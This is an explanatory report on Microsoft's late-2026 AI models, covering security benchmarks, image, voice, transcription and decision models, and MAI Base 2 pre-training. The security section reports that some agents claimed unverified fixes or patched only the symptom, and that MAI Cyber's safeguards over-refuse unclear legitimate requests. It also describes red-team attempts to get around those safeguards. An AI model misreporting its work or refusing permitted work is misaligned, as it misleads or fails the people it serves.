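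### What CyberGym-E2E measures

The "E2E" in CyberGym-E2E stands for "end to end". The agent gets the code and the tools to build the program, but no description of a flaw. It has to find a vulnerability, trigger it and repair it. The grader then makes up to four checks:

1. The agent's input crashes the original program.
2. The same input no longer crashes the program after the agent's patch.
3. The patched program still passes its existing tests, which the agent can't edit.
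4. The patch also stops the crash from the known vulnerability on which the task is based.

An agent succeeds if it passes the first three. The fourth shows whether it found the known flaw or another one. When Shi and colleagues tested the leading models of early 2026, with a limit of 90 minutes per task, they got these results:

| Model and spending limit per task | Repaired a flaw when given the crash | Found and repaired any flaw | Found and repaired the known flaw |
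| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4, $10 | 87.1% | 65.9% | 22.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, $10 | 83.0% | 43.8% | 20.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, $10 | 84.1% | 37.9% | 15.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, no limit | 85.8% | 62.6% | 26.2% |

All three models were good at repairing flaws when they were given an input that caused a crash and a log of what went wrong. They did much worse when they had to find the flaw themselves. Opus's success rate rose by almost 25 points without the spending limit.

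A model can score high on this benchmark and still miss many of a program's flaws. GPT-5.4 succeeded on 65.9% of tasks but found the known flaw in only 22.2%, because large programs often contain several vulnerabilities and any one of them is enough to succeed. A company securing its software needs to find the others too.

The test covers only memory errors in programs written mainly in C and C++, such as reading past the end of a stored list. These errors are common and dangerous, and checks built into the program can detect them automatically. Many other flaws, such as a web page that shows one customer another customer's records, cause no crash.

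A small share of the successful patches blocked the crash where it appeared but left the underlying mistake in place. In failed runs, agents sometimes claimed to have fixed a flaw without checking. Shi and colleagues therefore recommend reviewing the patches before using them.

### Does 92.3% beat 91.5%?

Microsoft reports that MAI Cyber 2 Flash succeeded on 92.3% of CyberGym-E2E tasks and GPT-6 Astra on 91.5%. The company started with 905 tasks, fewer than the 920 in the published benchmark. It removed 92 because they overlapped with its model's training data, which left 813.

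Removing those tasks was the right choice, but the model may still have an advantage. Four projects supply nearly a third of the published tasks, so its training may have included other flaws in the same programs.

If each model tried each task once, the percentages correspond to 750 and 744 successes. Microsoft's lead is then six tasks. The standard error, a measure of how much a score is likely to vary by chance, is

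$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

where *p* is the success rate and *n* the number of tasks. It comes to 0.9 points for Microsoft's model and 1.0 for Astra. For the difference between two separate samples of this size, it is about 1.35 points, well above the gap of 0.8. Two equally good models would differ by at least this much more than half the time.

Because both models faced the same tasks, a lead of six could be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, but only if Microsoft's model solved every task that Astra solved, plus six more. Microsoft AI's claim that its model "beats GPT-6 Astra's quality" is therefore too strong. The two models tied, which is still impressive for a model priced a hundred times lower.

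MAI Cyber 2 Flash and Astra had different reasoning budgets. TrustList reports "91.5% for a larger rival model using half the reasoning budget", which could mean that either model had the smaller budget. If Astra did, more reasoning might have put it ahead, though at a higher cost. If Microsoft's model did, its tie with Astra is more impressive.

TrustList's account also leaves out the harness, any spending limit and the exact meaning of "task success". These could greatly affect the scores. Both models scored higher on the whole job than any model in the June study scored on repairs alone. Newer models are much more capable, but a larger budget or a better harness may also have helped.

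### The test on web applications

Microsoft also tested the model on WebExploitBench, which covers some of the flaws that CyberGym-E2E leaves out. The benchmark comes from *AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) and contains 110 vulnerabilities in 15 real web applications, including WordPress. Of the vulnerabilities, 56 were publicly known, 18 were not, and the researchers added the other 36. The agent works through the website and cannot see the source code.

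At the same reasoning effort, MAI Cyber 2 Flash scored 40.4% and another company's security model scored 38.4%. With 110 vulnerabilities in the test, that is a difference of about two vulnerabilities. Each score has a standard error of nearly five percentage points, so this result is also a statistical tie.

Neither percentage matches a whole number of flaws out of 110. Microsoft may have averaged several runs or left out some tasks (40 and 38 out of 99 would fit exactly).

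The scores are high compared with those in the original study, where the best system, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex, found an average of 16.1% of the flaws per attempt when given only the website's address. Its score rose to 33.0% when Liu and colleagues also told it which pages were vulnerable and what kind of flaw each had. It is hard to tell how much of the improvement is real without knowing how much help Microsoft gave the models.

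Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes an outside test of the model's broader security skills, with 226 challenges on current software and hardware and no planted flaws. Astra solved 86 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34, but neither solved any in the hardest group. Microsoft's model may be as good as Astra at finding memory errors and still be far behind on work like this. No one had independently checked its November results at launch.

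### Where the 98% saving comes from

Microsoft's claim of less than 2% of Astra's cost per task follows largely from the price list. Each kind of token costs exactly one hundredth as much, so

$$\frac{\text{cost per task}_{\text{MAI}}}{\text{cost per task}_{\text{Astra}}} = \frac{1}{100} \times \frac{T_{\text{MAI}}}{T_{\text{Astra}}}$$

Here *T* is the number of tokens used on a task, weighted by price. For both models, one output token counts as much as five input tokens or 50 cached ones.

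If MAI Cyber 2 Flash and Astra used the same number of weighted tokens, Microsoft's model would cost 1% as much. Microsoft advertises "less than 2%", so its model used less than twice as many weighted tokens as Astra. It probably used more than Astra, since Microsoft could otherwise have advertised 1% or less. The saving therefore comes from the low price per token, and probably not from greater efficiency.

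Microsoft sells the model only as part of other products, not by the token, so competition hasn't tested the $0.10 and $0.50 prices it chose. As TrustList notes, Microsoft calculated what its tests would have cost, and customers may pay a different amount.

The prices are plausible, though. Microsoft says version 1.1 costs a quarter of MAI Code 1 Flash's price, which would be about $0.19 for input and $1.13 for output. The security model costs roughly half that. If it is also a small model, the difference could reflect lower computing costs, a decision to accept less profit, or both.

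Customers would also save less than 98% if MDASH still needed a large model for the hardest tasks. Suppose Astra costs $1 per task and Microsoft's model costs 2 cents. Running 100 tasks on Astra would cost $100. Running 90 of them on Microsoft's model and the other ten on Astra would cost $11.80, of which $10 would be for Astra. The saving would be 88%.

A low price also lets a company scan the same code many times. Microsoft's model costs less than 2% as much as Astra, so a company could run it at least 50 times for the price of one Astra run. How much repeated scans help depends on the work. In the web test, Liu and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 discovered 28.2% of the flaws over three attempts, compared with an average of 16.1% in one.

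Simple repetition was less useful in CyberGym-E2E, where agents that failed once usually failed again for similar reasons. A second attempt helped when the agent got a summary of the first and an explanation of why it failed. This raised Claude Opus 4.5's overall success rate from 34.1% to 41.2%. A system like MDASH, in which some agents check the work of others, could provide such feedback.

### Who can use it

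Microsoft offers MAI Cyber 2 Flash only inside its own security products. From mid-December 2026, the model will automatically replace the current Microsoft model in MDASH for eligible customers. One customer that tried it before the launch found that it used tokens 20% more efficiently than several older rival models.

When it released the July version, Microsoft explained that it restricts such models because finding and confirming a vulnerability helps criminals who want to exploit it as well as the people who need to repair it. Microsoft therefore reviews each customer before granting access to MAI Cyber 1 Flash. Inside MDASH, it can also monitor how people use the model and run code in isolated environments without internet access. These controls would be much harder to enforce if developers could connect the model to any software they liked.

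The main argument against the restriction is that attackers have alternatives. Microsoft itself sells GPT-6 Astra, which did about as well as MAI Cyber 2 Flash on CyberGym-E2E. OpenAI's safeguards may block some harmful requests, but a criminal who got past them would have a similarly capable model.

The restriction, then, mainly keeps attackers from getting the low price. That could still matter, because somebody who wants to break into any one of a thousand companies has to search a lot of code, which is far more practical at 2 cents a scan than at a dollar.

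The same price would help defenders who aren't Microsoft customers. Suleyman and Gallot argue that occasional scans are no longer enough because attackers can now find flaws so cheaply. This applies equally to the volunteers who maintain open-source software, many of whom have little money for security. All the vulnerabilities in CyberGym-E2E came from open-source projects, some of which are used in many commercial products. Giving their maintainers vetted access would help protect those products without opening the model to everyone.

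The restriction also makes it hard for outside researchers to check Microsoft's scores or look for weaknesses in the model's safeguards. It benefits Microsoft commercially, since a company that wants the model has to buy a Microsoft security product. That commercial interest is a reason to want more evidence for the safety argument, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

### Safety tests on the July model

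The safety tests in Microsoft's model card are for MAI Cyber 1 Flash. Microsoft trained that model to do defensive work, such as repairing flaws, and to refuse offensive work. It also made the initial safeguards cautious, so the model may refuse an unclear request even from someone with a legitimate purpose, which can stop a security team's investigation halfway.

Microsoft's AI Red Team, which attacks the company's own models to find weaknesses, measured MAI Cyber 2 Flash's ability to do dangerous work in an environment cut off from the internet. An automated system then tried to get around the model's safeguards, using more than a million conversations designed for that purpose. Security experts also tested the model by hand in realistic workflows. An outside organisation, which the card doesn't name, carried out its own assessment and found no critical problems, though there may be less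 serious ones.

The model scored zero on all three parts of ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can turn flaws in operating systems, browsers and other programs into working attacks, but it scored 31.4% on CVEBench, which covers known flaws in web applications. Microsoft ran both tests after safety training, so a failure could mean that the model lacked the skill or that it refused to use it. The difference matters because an attacker may get around the model's safeguards but would find it harder to supply a missing skill.

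TrustList's summary of the November launch mentions no safety tests on MAI Cyber 2 Flash. The July results are a poor substitute, because the new model can work with four times as much code at once and matched one of OpenAI's strongest models at finding and repairing flaws. A new model card that repeated those tests with and without the safeguards would show whether the model's ability to attack software has grown as well.

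## The image, voice, medical transcription and decision models

Developers rank image models mostly by asking people to vote, because a test suite can show that code runs or that a patch works but not that one picture looks better than another.

### MAI Image 2.7

MAI Image 2.7 makes and edits pictures. Users can give it text, a picture to change, reference pictures, and material from the web. Microsoft AI puts most emphasis on precise edits. If a shop wants a new price on an old poster, for example, the lettering should match the original and the product in the photo should keep its shape.

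Microsoft advertises first place on the Image Edit leaderboard of Artificial Analysis, the firm that also tested its speech models. On leaderboards of this kind, two models carry out the same instruction, and a voter picks the result they prefer without knowing which model made which. The site then turns the votes into Elo ratings, a system that comes from chess. Under the usual formula, a model with rating *R*<sub>A</sub> should beat a model with rating *R*<sub>B</sub> with probability

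$$P(\text{A beats B}) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

Only the difference between the ratings matters. Two models with equal ratings should each win half the time, and a model with a 100-point lead should win 64% of votes. The site chooses the ratings that best fit all the votes, so it can rank two models that voters have rarely compared directly. If A gets 60% of the votes against B, and B gets 60% against C, the formula predicts 69% for A against C.

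At launch, MAI Image 2.7 led MAI Image 2.6 by 65 points on the editing board. By the formula, voters should prefer the new model's edit about 59% of the time. That is a real improvement, but someone who edits pictures only occasionally may not notice it.

Microsoft's MAI Image 2.5 entered Arena's text-to-image leaderboard in third place, according to Microsoft AI's *MAI-Image-2.5 launches at No. 3 on Arena* (2026), and Arena's image-editing leaderboard in second, according to Microsoft AI's *MAI Image 2.5 launches at No. 2 for image editing on Arena*. Its successor, MAI Image 2.6, took second place on the text-to-image leaderboard in August. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Image-2.6 launches at No. 2 on Arena* (2026) reports that it leads version 2.5 by 79 points, which corresponds to winning about 61% of votes between the two. The gain was larger, at 91 points, for pictures that contain writing, which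 image models have long tended to misspell.

The 79 points and the 65 cannot be added to show that version 2.7 is 144 points better than version 2.5, because the first number is Arena's score for new pictures and the second is Artificial Analysis's score for edits. Each site has its own voters, instructions and set of competing models. With two sites and two kinds of task, a company also has four chances to come first and can advertise whichever result looks best. The rank dates from launch, and a rival's next release can change it.

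Microsoft, citing Artificial Analysis, says MAI Image 2.7 ranked above OpenAI's GPT Image 2.6 and cost 20% as much. This is a stronger price claim than the one for MAI Code 2, which by Microsoft's own figures is cheaper than its rivals but slightly worse. The saving needs checking, because Microsoft compares the rank with GPT Image 2.6 "models", in the plural, but the price with GPT Image 2.6. OpenAI has sold its image models with several quality settings at very different prices, so the saving depends on which setting a customer would otherwise use.

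A smaller version, MAI Image 2.7 Flash, costs less than half as much as the main model. If the 20% figure is correct, Flash costs less than a tenth as much as GPT Image 2.6.

The price is harder to compare with that of MAI Image 2.5. invideo's *MAI Image 2.5* (2026) lists that family at $19.50 per million image output tokens for Flash and $106 for Pro, the version intended for the highest quality. A 1,000-token picture would cost about 2 cents with Flash and 11 cents with Pro. Larger or more detailed pictures generally take more tokens, so a lower token price does not guarantee a cheaper picture.

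Microsoft uses these models heavily in its own products. The earlier MAI models already ran in Bing, PowerPoint, OneDrive and Dynamics 365, according to Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI Image 2.5 Pro and MAI Voice 2 Flash*. MAI Image 2.7 is now the default in Bing Image Creator, which is free to use, so Microsoft pays for the images. A model that is cheaper to run would save Microsoft money there even if no outside developer bought it.

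### MAI Realtime 1

MAI Realtime 1 takes in speech and answers in speech. Developers have usually built such voice agents by chaining separate models, and Microsoft AI has recommended that design for its own products. In its version, MAI Transcribe 1 turns the caller's words into text, a language model writes the reply, and MAI Voice 1 reads it aloud.

A chain also needs two less obvious parts, voice activity detection, which detects whether anyone is speaking, and turn-taking, which determines whether the caller has finished. Kim (2026), in *Introducing Eleven Realtime*, lists both among the things a developer has to choose and tune. Turn-taking is surprisingly hard because people pause before they have finished. A caller reading out a card number, for example, stops after every few digits. If the agent waits too briefly, it talks over the next group, and if it waits too long, every reply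 feels slow.

The delays in a chain add up roughly like this:

| Stage | Delay in seconds |
| --- | --- |
| Waiting to be sure that the caller has finished | 0.50 |
| Completing the transcript | 0.13 |
| Writing the start of the reply | 0.50 |
| Producing the first sound | 0.20 |
| Total | 1.33 |

Artificial Analysis measured the 1.33-second transcription delay in its test of Microsoft's streaming transcription model, according to Le Fil IA's *Microsoft AI lance MAI-Transcribe-2-Streaming, modèle de transcription vocale en temps réel* (2026). The other three values are plausible figures chosen for illustration. People in ordinary conversation often leave a gap of only about a fifth of a second, so this delay is noticeable.

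Transcription accounts for only a tenth of this total, so a speech-to-speech model, which works directly on the sound, would save little time just by skipping the transcript. It can save more by shortening the wait before it answers. A speaker's voice usually falls at the end of a sentence and stays level in the middle of a card number, and a model that detects this can answer without waiting for half a second of silence. It can also start speaking before it has generated the whole reply.

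Chains can recover some of that time too. Microsoft's streaming model produces a first provisional transcript after about 0.12 seconds, so a language model can start drafting a reply while the caller is still talking. If the caller then says something unexpected, the system discards the draft, but its tokens are still billed.

A transcript also leaves out tone of voice. A caller who says "fine" may be satisfied or about to cancel their account, and the transcript is the same in both cases. A direct model can, at least in principle, use the tone to distinguish them.

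The two designs differ most in how they handle interruptions. Suppose an airline's agent is saying "Your flight leaves at nine from gate twelve", and the caller breaks in after "nine". In a chain, the software must detect the new speech, stop the audio, work out how much the caller heard and delete the rest from the conversation history. If it skips the last step, the agent will later reply as if the caller knows the gate. The software also has to distinguish "no, wait" from the "mm-hm" of a caller who is just listening.

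A full-duplex model listens and speaks at the same time, so it can handle these cases without a separate set of rules. In August, Enterprise DNA (2026) passed on a report that a hidden test version of MAI Realtime worked this way. This evidence is second-hand and predates the model's release, so the finished version may differ. If it does work this way, Microsoft has only matched OpenAI here, because GPT-Live-1, which OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* introduced to developers on 10 September, already listens while it speaks.

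Direct models must answer within a fraction of a second, which leaves them little time to reason. GPT-Live-1 gets around this by passing harder reasoning, and actions such as looking something up, to other models. The conversation may therefore flow well until the caller asks for something difficult, and then the delay returns.

Direct models are also harder to supervise. A chain produces the reply as text before anyone hears it, so a company has a chance to stop its agent from promising a refund that the rules don't allow. With a direct model, the customer may already have heard the first half of the promise. That could be a good reason for a bank or an insurer to accept a slower agent.

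The term "speech-to-speech" doesn't always identify a product's design. ElevenLabs sells Eleven Realtime as speech-to-speech, but Kim describes it as built on a "cascaded architecture", a chain that the company has assembled and tuned in advance. Microsoft AI's short description of MAI Realtime 1, "natural speech-to-speech conversations", doesn't make clear whether it is cascaded too.

A customer choosing between voice agents is therefore better off measuring what callers experience. The most useful measure is the time between the caller's last word and the agent's first. The slowest replies matter as much as the average, because an agent that usually answers in half a second but takes four seconds on every tenth turn will still annoy people. Customers can also count how often the agent interrupts and how many callers get what they phoned for, since a quick, pleasant agent can still book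 the wrong flight.

### Dragon Copilot Transcribe

Transcribing a conversation between a doctor and a patient, as Dragon Copilot Transcribe does, is harder than transcribing a speech. Two or more people talk over each other, often some distance from the microphone. Patients describe symptoms in everyday words, and doctors answer with drug names, doses and abbreviations. The transcript has to show who said what, since "I stopped taking it" means something different if the doctor says it. Missing a small word can also reverse the meaning, as when "no chest pain" becomes "chest pain".

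The standard measure of transcription is the word error rate. A person first writes down exactly what the speakers said. The test then counts the smallest number of changes that would turn this reference into the model's transcript:

$$\text{word error rate} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

*S* is the number of words the model replaced with others, *D* the number it left out, *I* the number it added, and *N* the number of words in the reference. Because added words count as errors, the rate can exceed 100%.

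Suppose a doctor says these 20 words:

> Please take hydroxyzine twenty-five milligrams at bedtime for the itching, and call me if it makes you feel too drowsy.

A medical transcript with fewer errors can be more dangerous. One model leaves out "please", "the" and "feel" from a 20-word passage, which gives it an error rate of 15% but won't harm the patient. Another model makes only one error, a rate of 5%, but it writes "hydralazine", a drug that lowers blood pressure, instead of "hydroxyzine", an antihistamine.

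A ten-minute appointment might run to 1,500 words and mention ten drugs. A model that got every drug name wrong and every other word right would have an error rate of 0.7%, which looks excellent.

A better test would count errors in drug names, doses, negations and diagnoses separately. It would also report how many appointments contain at least one such error, because small error rates add up over an appointment. If a model gets each drug name right 98% of the time, and the errors are independent, the chance that it gets all ten right in an appointment with ten drug names is 0.98<sup>10</sup>, or about 82%, so nearly one in five such appointments would have a wrong drug name in the transcript.

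The outside evidence on Microsoft's speech technology concerns general speech. Artificial Analysis measured a word error rate of 2.5% for MAI Transcribe 2 Streaming, the live version of the model on which Dragon Copilot Transcribe runs. The closest rivals were not far behind in accuracy:

| Model | Word error rate | Seconds from end of speech to final text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MAI Transcribe 2 Streaming | 2.5% | 0.13 |
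| xAI's Grok Voice Transcribe 2.0 | 2.7% | 0.49 |
| Meta's Muse Voice Transcribe | 3.1% | 0.16 |
| Cartesia's Ink-2 | 4.0% | 0.07 |

The test used about eight hours of audio. At 150 words a minute, that is around 72,000 words, so Microsoft's lead over xAI comes to roughly 140 words. Half the score came from AA-AgentTalk. The rest came from VoxPopuli, a set of speeches in the European Parliament, and Earnings22, a set of companies' calls with investors. These recordings include accents and technical terms, but speeches and investor calls are very different from a medical examination where the patient is coughing.

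The result is encouraging for the underlying technology, but it is weak evidence of how accurately the clinical model transcribes drug names. If that model also got 2.5% of words wrong, its transcript of a 1,500-word appointment would contain about 38 errors. Most would probably be harmless, but the word error rate doesn't identify the harmful ones.

Microsoft's *MAI-Transcribe-2.5* (2026), published on 3 December, describes the company's newest general model, which accepts up to 10,000 "bias keywords", words that the customer expects to come up. A hospital could load the names of all the drugs it uses, and the model would then be less likely to turn a rare name into a common English phrase. This wouldn't settle the example above, though, because hydroxyzine and hydralazine would both be on the list. The model would have to use the context, and the word "itching" is a strong clue.

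MAI Transcribe 2.5 covers 65 languages and costs $0.10 per hour of audio. Transcribing a 20-minute appointment would cost about 3 cents, compared with 18 cents at the streaming model's October price. Both prices are for developers. A hospital that buys Dragon Copilot is paying for an assistant built around the transcript. A missed error could easily cost more than years of savings on transcription.

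Dragon Copilot drafts medical notes from conversations, so transcription errors can also end up in the notes. A wrong drug name that would look like a slip in the transcript looks like a deliberate choice under "Medication" in the note. The doctor is supposed to check the draft, but may read it quickly at the end of a long day. Linking each line of the note to the recording would make checking easier, because the doctor could listen to just the relevant few seconds.

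### Microsoft Decision 1.1

Decision 1.1 takes a situation, a question and a fixed set of possible answers, and returns a probability for each answer. *Microsoft-Decision-1 available in Microsoft Foundry* (Nopanen, 2026) sorts the questions that Decision 1.1's predecessor could handle into "yes/no, which one, how much". A company might ask whether an agent's next step is safe to run, whether a support request should go to billing or engineering, or how well an answer meets a set standard. Nopanen suggests that large language models are poorly matched to such work.

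A decision model is cheaper to run than an ordinary language model because it reads the input and scores all the options in a single pass, while an ordinary model needs another pass for every token of its answer. Microsoft can afford to charge nothing for output because a decision model produces hardly any.

Speed matters because software often makes decisions one after another. Achint Srivastava, the Microsoft vice president who announced Decision 1, gives the example of 20 decisions in sequence, where an extra tenth of a second on each adds two seconds. In Microsoft's tests in October, Decision 1 was 35 times faster than OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and 4.5 times faster than Quyet-1.0-Large, the runner-up. Microsoft says version 1.1 is more than twice as fast as Decision 1.

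Much of that gain probably comes from a different foundation. Microsoft built Decision 1 on Qwen3.5-9B, a nine-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Alibaba. It built Decision 1.1 on Google's Gemma 4 26B A4, which has 26 billion parameters but only about four billion active ones (the "A4" in its name), so it needs less than half the computation for each token. Srivastava had said that Microsoft would soon move the model to other foundations, including its own and OpenAI's. Less than six weeks later, Microsoft picked one of Google's, which suggests that the team was free to choose whatever worked best.

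The new version also accepts images, so a company could sort support requests by the screenshots that customers attach. It can pick one option or mark every option that applies. For example, it could assign a complaint about a double charge after a failed update to both billing and technical support.

商傳媒's *微軟 Ignite 發表自研 AI 模型 力推企業基礎建設叫陣同業* (2026) reports that more than 4,000 business customers have adopted the model. That would be remarkable on its first day, so the number probably includes users of Decision 1. The number also doesn't separate companies that send millions of requests from those that have tried the model once.

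On 102 benchmarks with more than 385,000 questions, none of them used in training, Decision 1.1 was right 78.8% of the time on average. It led in seven of the nine categories that Microsoft tested. The October version had come first on 36 benchmarks, but the two averages can't be compared because they cover different numbers of tests. The average also mixes questions of very different difficulty, since guessing gets half of yes/no questions right but only a tenth of those with ten options.

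At 78.8% accuracy, Microsoft's decision model would get 212,000 of every million decisions wrong, which is a lot for software that acts on the answer. If each mistake cost just one cent to fix, the total would be $2,120, about a hundred times the $21 that the model charges for a million short decisions. Simple routing may well be easier than Microsoft's benchmarks, but most customers would still gain more from a small improvement in accuracy than from a large price cut.

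The probabilities offer a way around this. If they are well calibrated, then among all the answers to which the model gives 90%, about 90% are correct. Software can act on the confident answers and send the rest to a person. If a human check costs *r* and a mistake costs *L*, acting automatically is cheaper when the probability *p* of being right satisfies

$$p > 1 - \frac{r}{L}$$

If it costs 50 cents to have somebody look at a complaint and $5 to deal with one that went to the wrong department, the software should act on its own whenever the model is more than 90% sure. Microsoft says it improved calibration in version 1.1, which makes thresholds like this more reliable.

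The method works less well where mistakes are very expensive. If an agent's next command might destroy $50,000 worth of data, and a check costs $5, the threshold rises to 99.99%. At that level the model should be wrong once in 10,000 decisions, but a company would have to review tens of thousands of decisions to verify that, and few will. A person should check every such command, or the software should block it.

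Customers can also use decision models to grade other AI systems. *Microsoft-Decision-1 as a judge in Foundry Evaluations* (Kim and Qardahji, 2026) suggests questions such as whether an agent followed a policy or finished its task. The usual alternative is a language model that writes a paragraph to justify its verdict. A decision model returns only a probability, which is quicker and cheaper but leaves no explanation to examine when the verdict looks wrong.

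An imperfect judge also makes good and bad systems look more alike. Suppose the judge is right 80% of the time, whether the agent succeeded or failed. An agent that really succeeds on 90% of tasks would score 74%, and one that succeeds on 80% would score 68%, so the ten-point difference shrinks to six. The better agent still scores higher, but it takes more test cases to be sure. If the judge is also more lenient towards one agent's style, the worse agent can score higher.

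Microsoft sells a close competitor to its own decision model. *Use the Azure OpenAI Decisions API* (Microsoft, 2026) describes a Foundry service that uses OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna to answer the same three kinds of question about text and images. Luna is OpenAI's small model, so it is a closer rival than GPT-6 Sol, which would be a poor choice for sorting complaints if speed were the priority. A customer with a few hundred past decisions and their correct answers could test both services on them in an afternoon, and would learn more from the results than from an average over 102 benchmarks.

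## Pre-training the MAI Base 2 model

In August and September 2026, while preparing its smaller models for Ignite, Microsoft trained a far larger one, MAI Base 2. It is a base model, trained to predict text but not yet to follow instructions, use tools or finish a task. Microsoft AI (2026) announced it on 15 October in *Frontier Pre-training at Microsoft AI*. It is not one of the seven November releases.

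It is unclear whether any of the seven models descends from Base 2. Decision 1.1 doesn't, since Microsoft built it on Google's Gemma 4, and Dragon Copilot Transcribe runs on a speech model from September. The coding models are the most likely candidates, but no known evidence ties them to Base 2. Microsoft would have had only about seven weeks, from the end of September to the launch, to shrink the model, teach it to use tools and test it. Code 2's full price is also close to that of June's small coding model, which has one-sixteenth as many active parameters as Base 2, so if Code 2 does come from Base 2, it is probably a much smaller version.

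### Total and active parameters

During pre-training, the model reads part of a text and gives a probability to every token that might come next. The training software then adjusts the parameters so that the actual next token would have been a little more likely. After trillions of repetitions, the model has learned grammar, facts and much of the logic of code and mathematics, because all of these help it predict the next token. It is still a poor assistant, and may well follow a question with five more questions, since lists of questions are common on the web.

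Most of a large language model's parameters are normally in its feed-forward networks, the parts of each layer that process every token separately. A mixture of experts replaces such a network with many smaller ones, called experts, and adds a router that sends each token to a few of them. MAI Base 1, the base model behind June's MAI Thinking 1, has 512 experts in each mixture-of-experts layer, and the router picks eight for each token, according to Microsoft AI's June technical report, *MAI-Thinking-1*. The model learns during training which tokens to send to which experts, and the resulting division often doesn't match recognisable fields of expertise.

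The computation for each token depends mostly on the active parameters, but the memory the model needs depends on the total, because the next token might go to any of the experts. Le Monde Informatique's *Microsoft muscle ses modèles IA avec MAI-Base-2* reports that Base 2 has 2.8 trillion parameters (sometimes rounded to three trillion), of which 80 billion are active. At one byte per parameter, the weights alone would take up 2.8 terabytes of memory.

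The table lists MAI Base 2 alongside its predecessor and the Chinese model Microsoft compares it to. *DeepSeek V4* gives the Chinese model's size and training data.

| | MAI Base 1 | MAI Base 2 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total parameters | About 1 trillion | 2.8 trillion | 1.6 trillion |
| Active parameters | 35 billion | 80 billion | 49 billion |
| Pre-training tokens | 30 trillion | 50 trillion | More than 32 trillion |
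| Tokens per active parameter | About 860 | 625 | About 650 |
| Estimated operations | 6.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 2.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 9.4 × 10<sup>24</sup> |

About 18% of Base 2's training tokens, or nine trillion, relate to images, which leaves 41 trillion for everything else. Base 1 was trained on web pages, PDFs, books, journals and code, so the increase in that kind of material was closer to a third than to the two-thirds increase in total tokens.

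Microsoft trained Base 2 on 16,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips for 38 days. It trained Base 1 on 8,192 GB200s. Base 1 is a different model from MAI-1, an older Microsoft model. According to Lockwood's *mai 1*, MAI-1 used about 15,000 H100s, an older Nvidia chip.

### How much computation the training took

A common rule of thumb estimates the computation from the number of active parameters (*N*) and the number of training tokens (*D*):

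$$C \approx 6 \times N \times D$$

The six comes from counting arithmetic. To make a prediction, the model does roughly one multiplication and one addition per active parameter for each token. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as much again. For Base 2, the formula gives

$$6 \times (80 \times 10^{9}) \times (50 \times 10^{12}) = 2.4 \times 10^{25}$$

operations, nearly four times as many as for Base 1. The increase comes from 2.3 times as many active parameters and 1.7 times as many tokens.

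The reported hardware is roughly consistent with this. Spread over 16,000 chips and 38 days, the total comes to about 460 trillion operations per second per chip, a little under a fifth of a GB200's theoretical speed at 16-bit precision. Large training runs never reach the theoretical speed, because chips wait for data from one another and sometimes fail.

The estimate excludes test runs, failed runs, post-training and the computation needed to compare each token with earlier ones, which grows with the length of the text. For Base 1, it also excludes mid-training, a later stage on 3.55 trillion more carefully chosen tokens. Including that stage would raise the figure to about 7 × 10<sup>24</sup>. Microsoft has since post-trained Base 2 with Rocket, its reinforcement learning system, and compared the result with Claude Opus 4.8.

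Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, published the cost of its own runs on GB200s in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026). At those rates, Base 2's main run would have cost between $60 million and $75 million. This is only a rough guide, because Microsoft owns its chips and may use them more or less efficiently than Magic does.

Microsoft trained both models on far more text than would make the most efficient use of a training budget. For its own designs, it estimates that the most efficient amount is about 100 to 200 tokens per active parameter. It uses 500 to 1,000 in its main runs because this produces a smaller model of similar quality, which costs more to train but less to run for each request.

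### Choosing changes on a ladder of smaller models

A run of this size is too expensive to repeat with one setting changed, so Microsoft tries ideas on smaller models first. Because many tricks that help a small model help a large one much less, it tests ideas on a series of model sizes, which it calls a scaling ladder. The ladder for Base 1 ran from a model with 12 layers and 365 million active parameters to one with 78 layers and 35.6 billion. Within an experiment, every model trains on the same number of tokens per active parameter.

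To score the models, Microsoft measures how well they predict text that it has kept out of the training data. The measure is the average negative log-likelihood, often just called the loss:

$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p_i$$

Here *p*<sub>i</sub> is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A lower loss means better predictions. If the model gave every correct token a probability of 50%, the loss would be 0.69, and at 90% it would be 0.11.

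Microsoft had practical reasons to prefer the loss to exam questions. A small base model can fail a multiple-choice test because it can't follow the format, even if it has learned the material. Exams also take longer to run, and public ones leak into training data, often through copies on GitHub. The loss takes little compute to measure and improves fairly smoothly with model size.

The combined score draws on nearly 40 sets of held-out text. Coding counts for half of it, mathematics and science for 17.5% each, general knowledge for 10% and languages other than English for 5%. The coding material includes private Microsoft code, and some of the mathematics comes from solutions Microsoft commissioned. Microsoft chose these weights as much to suit its products, which include a coding assistant, as for scientific reasons.

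Microsoft then fits a curve to the losses of its current design at different amounts of computation *C*:

$$L = A\,C^{-\alpha} + E$$

*A* and α describe how the loss falls as computation grows, and *E* is the part of the loss that more computation cannot remove. When a new design reaches a loss of *L′* with computation *C′*, Microsoft uses the curve to find how much computation the old design would need for the same loss, then divides that by *C′*. A result of 1.3 means the old design would need 30% more computation. If the advantage holds at larger sizes, the change becomes part of the next ladder.

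One decision in the June report shows how this works, and how a rejected idea can come back. Base 1 uses experts only in every other layer. Microsoft also tried them in every layer, and the better variant scored 1.03 when the researchers counted operations, a slight improvement. It scored only 0.82 when they counted training time, because the chips handled the extra experts badly, so Microsoft kept the alternating layout.

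For Base 2, engineers improved the memory management and spread the work more evenly among experts. Le Monde Informatique reports that the expert layers went from using 24% of the chips' capacity to 35%. This made it practical to put experts in every layer, a design that had always been about as good as the alternative on paper.

### Matching DeepSeek with a twelfth of the computation

Suleyman told employees on 15 October that Base 2 needed a twelfth as much computation as a DeepSeek model, according to 凤凰网's *微软AI负责人：新基础模型超越OpenAI同类产品，算力仅为其四分之一* (2026), which relays a report by Business Insider. He didn't name the DeepSeek model, but Microsoft's announcement makes the comparison with DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base.

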